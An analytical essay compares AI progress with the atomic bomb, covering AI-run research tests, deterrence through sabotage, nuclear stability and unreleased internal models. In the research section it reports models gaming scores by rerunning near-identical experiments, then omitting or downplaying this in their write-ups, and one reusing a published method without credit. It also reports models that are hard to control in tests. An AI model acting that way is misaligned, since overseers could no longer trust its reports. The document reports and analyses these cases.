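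An observer in 1870 who reasoned from the sun would still not have predicted a bomb. One reader of the dialogue objected that the sun releases its energy extremely slowly. A resting human body gives off several thousand times as much heat per kilogram. The observer might well have imagined something like Wells's bombs, which burned for weeks. Another reader thought that similar reasoning would have led people to expect personal jetpacks and routine trips to Mars. A careful observer would have concluded only that a much larger store of energy might exist, without knowing whether anyone could release it quickly or on Earth.

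Commenters on the 2021 conversation debated what people could have predicted in 1800. One argued that they could have predicted that any such weapon would need a large and expensive project, because the easily made combinations of ordinary materials would already have occurred naturally or by accident. Another replied that everything people had observed by 1800 was equally consistent with the first nuclear explosion setting off its surroundings.

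Following the trend in explosives misled some people about the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in 1945, said that the bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Physicists who had measured the masses of atoms had a much better idea of how much energy it could release.

In the analogy with AI, the human brain takes the place of the sun. It proves that general intelligence is possible and can run on very little power. As a reader of the dialogue recognised, the analogy fails at Kelvin's calculation, which gave the catastrophist an argument that no scaled-up version of a known energy source could explain the sun. Nobody has shown that scaled-up versions of known AI methods cannot reach human ability, and these methods have come much closer to it since 2022.

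Another commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* compared the bomb with the steam engine. Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, and Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of steam engine efficiency only in 1824, whereas the mathematics of the bomb came before the bomb itself. The commenter exaggerated in calling the first bombs close to the physical optimum, since by 1960 some devices released 1,000 times as much energy for their weight. But theory did play a different role in the two inventions, and AI is more like the steam engine, because companies find out what a new model can do by training and testing it. This makes clumsy early versions more likely, as it did with steam, but it also means that an unusually capable model can surprise the people who made it.

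### How well AI does AI research

Runaway self-improvement requires AI that can make discoveries about AI without help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model being tested had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

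On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

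The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, which made the task easier for them. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so these models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. A single task is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, but a score of 15 percent is at least a partial success, so AI systems that do research can evidently exist in weak versions, unlike atomic bombs.

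A second test reached a similar result by a different method. Researchers gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes such open questions from tasks where success is easy to check. It appeared on AI as Normal Technology, a website run by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

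AI has done much better at the second sort. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 an AI system wrote code for one step of a protein-modelling program that ran over 15 percent better than the best human versions. The expert engineers who had set the task called the result legitimate and said its strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". Muon, a training technique that people invented in 2024, cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 percent. It came from original mathematical research, and mathematics is easy to check. AI's weakness at open-ended research may therefore reflect the difficulty of telling good research from bad during training more than a lack of new ideas.

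These tests also go out of date quickly. METR's November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities are getting harder to measure. In July OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet one of them, Sol, had carried out the later stages of training for the smaller Luna from a rather vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The best models of November still could not replace a research organisation's staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

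Partial automation does not guarantee a gradual effect. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Suppose there are exactly 60 tasks of equal length, people and AI do them one after another, and AI does its share 1,000 times faster than people:

| Tasks that AI does | Speed of the whole process |
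|---|---|
| 30 of 60 | 2 times |
| 54 of 60 | 10 times |
| 59 of 60 | 57 times |
| 60 of 60 | 1,000 times |

Automating the last task multiplies the speed by almost 18, because until then everything has to wait for people. Christiano expects a smaller final jump, with people adding only modestly to the output by the time AI replaces them. Companies can also move staff to the remaining tasks or find ways around those tasks. Some delays would remain even without human researchers, since an experiment that needs 3,000 hours of chip time still needs them when an AI designs it.

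### Wonder weapons and sabotage

Governments worry more about what a rival might gain from AI research than about the research process. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, listed the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" as one of five problems to prepare for. Their example is an AI so good at finding flaws in computer systems that it could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. They thought that breakthroughs had rarely produced such weapons, with nuclear weapons as a notable exception.

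Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, start from this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare the only country with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. They argue that rivals would not wait for that to happen, so states should deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The measures range from spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction". This stand-off rests on the same fear of a sudden shift in power that drives preventive wars.

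Critics answered that a threat needs a line for the other side not to cross, and gradual progress has no such line. No single new model would seem to justify a war, so a government could advance in small steps until it was too late to stop it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, published a related objection about detection. In 1949 American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended. An AI that begins to improve itself will leave no debris to collect, and even its owners may recognise the change only later.

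The proposal would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no people involved. This is clearer than a line at some level of ability, although vague lines have also deterred governments. NATO, for example, never spelled out which Soviet move in Europe would bring a nuclear response. But full automation is an awkward place for a line. In the example of the 60 tasks, research runs at 57 times its old speed just before the last task is automated and 1,000 times just after. A rival that strikes when it sees 59 automated tasks is attacking something its opponent can still describe as ordinary software development, while a rival that waits for the sixtieth may have only weeks to act.

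Sabotage could also drive companies and governments to train models in hidden or protected sites, making the next project harder to watch, as happened in Iraq after 1981. The threat of sabotage works best while AI research needs large, visible data centres and rivals have good spies inside them.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of this would happen so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly thinks that a country's ability to absorb a technology often matters more to its national power than inventing it first.

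Their argument is strong for hospitals, factories and armies but weaker for hacking, because an attacker can use a new model at once without the victim having to adopt anything. Yudkowsky also accepts that law and bureaucracy would hold back most economic uses of AI, but he draws the opposite lesson. If nobody may use AI to build houses or approve medicines, the economy will give little sign of how capable AI has become.

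### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

A country with far better AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after a surprise attack. AI could undermine that ability by finding all of a rival's weapons, cutting the communications that control them, or shooting down whatever the rival launched.

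All three are very hard. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can hide mobile missiles with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires good AI. If a first strike destroyed the British government, its submarine commanders would open a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real targets.

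The need to destroy everything creates a threshold, which works like the 50-step hacking attack. Suppose a country has 200 weapons and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would completely change the prospects for a strike, but it would be almost impossible to verify. A president would have to trust an untested estimate to within a fraction of a percent, and the failures would not be independent, because one good decoy might save dozens of weapons. Some strategists argue that even partial success would be valuable, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On their view, AI could shift the balance well before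 it made a perfect strike possible.

Winter-Levy thought the danger depended on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than rivals adapt, which would open "windows of vulnerability". He gave a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all. The danger also depends on how visible the change is. Filling the oceans with sensors or building a missile shield would take years, and rivals would see it happening. If an AI found more in the satellite images a country already collects, there would be no outward sign, so rivals might not know that they needed to respond.

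He expected politics and institutions to slow the leader down even if the technology arrived overnight. Armed forces need time to test a system and plan around it, and political leaders understand what nuclear war looks like much better than what losing an AI race would mean. But rivals who fear a breakthrough might take measures that make an accidental war more likely, even if the breakthrough never comes. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) mentions two such measures, giving more people the authority to launch and building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically.

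Goldstein and Salib also describe an outcome between dominance and stalemate. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country's survival is at stake, so they would not stop a state with superior AI from winning proxy wars and regional disputes. The loser of the race would keep its territory but lose much of its influence elsewhere. AI could produce this outcome gradually, without a wonder weapon.

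### Stronger models behind closed doors

Gradual progress is a warning only to people who can see it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that are difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees want the companies to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, while others want them to stop training new ones.

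AI models that the public cannot use have already affected it. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models were also behind several serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it.

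Holding models back would turn steady progress inside a company into jumps for everyone else. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, and companies released nothing for a year, the next public model could handle tasks about six times as long as the last one could. After two years, the tasks would be about 34 times as long. Defenders would lose the chance to use each new model to find flaws in their own systems, and rival governments would have to guess what the unreleased models could do.

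The Manhattan Project had no customers to lose by keeping the bomb secret, whereas AI companies have funded each generation of models largely by selling the previous one or by promising investors future sales. A company that stopped selling its models to keep them secret would lose revenue and give competitors an opening. Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their best models to themselves and use them to build products for science, mathematics and business, which they sell. Outsiders would then see some of what the models can do, but not the abilities that nobody sells, including those most useful as weapons.

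The existence of such models seems much harder to keep secret than their abilities. Dozens of insiders talked to a reporter within months, but they could describe the models only in general terms, and nobody outside could test them. The Soviet Union was better informed about the bomb in 1945, when its spies had the design.

### Copying software and copying bombs

The United States took years to build up a stock of atomic bombs after 1945, because every bomb needed its own fissile material. An AI model is a file, and one containing a trillion one-byte numbers could be sent over a fast commercial connection of ten gigabits per second in under 15 minutes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a company making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Goldstein and Salib quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a "country of geniuses" in every data centre.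 AI might therefore have no equivalent of the years between the first bomb and a useful arsenal.

The number of copies of an AI that can run at once is limited by hardware and electricity. A company that has just trained a model already owns enough chips to run thousands of copies, but adding many more means building data centres. Physical weapons take even longer to produce. An AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, but its owner could still wait a year for the first thousand. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform manufacturing, argues that better software alone is not enough to change the physical world quickly, because factories and robots would have to multiply too.

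Attacks on computers avoid that delay. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's hardest network cost $168. Sweeney puts the cost of the Nagasaki bomb at about $335 million in 2014 dollars, enough for about two million such runs. Most of those runs would achieve little, because defenders can repair a flaw everywhere once they see an attacker use it. An attacker with many copies of the model would therefore have a strong reason to use them all at once, before the repairs began.

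Easy copying also helps rivals. A spy who stole the plans of the bomb in 1945 still left his government with years of work to produce plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a model's file needs only the chips to run it. Rivals can also catch up by training their own models. In the summer of 2026, the best freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, while the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a follower four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and a half as long as the leader's. That estimate covers only the models that companies have released.
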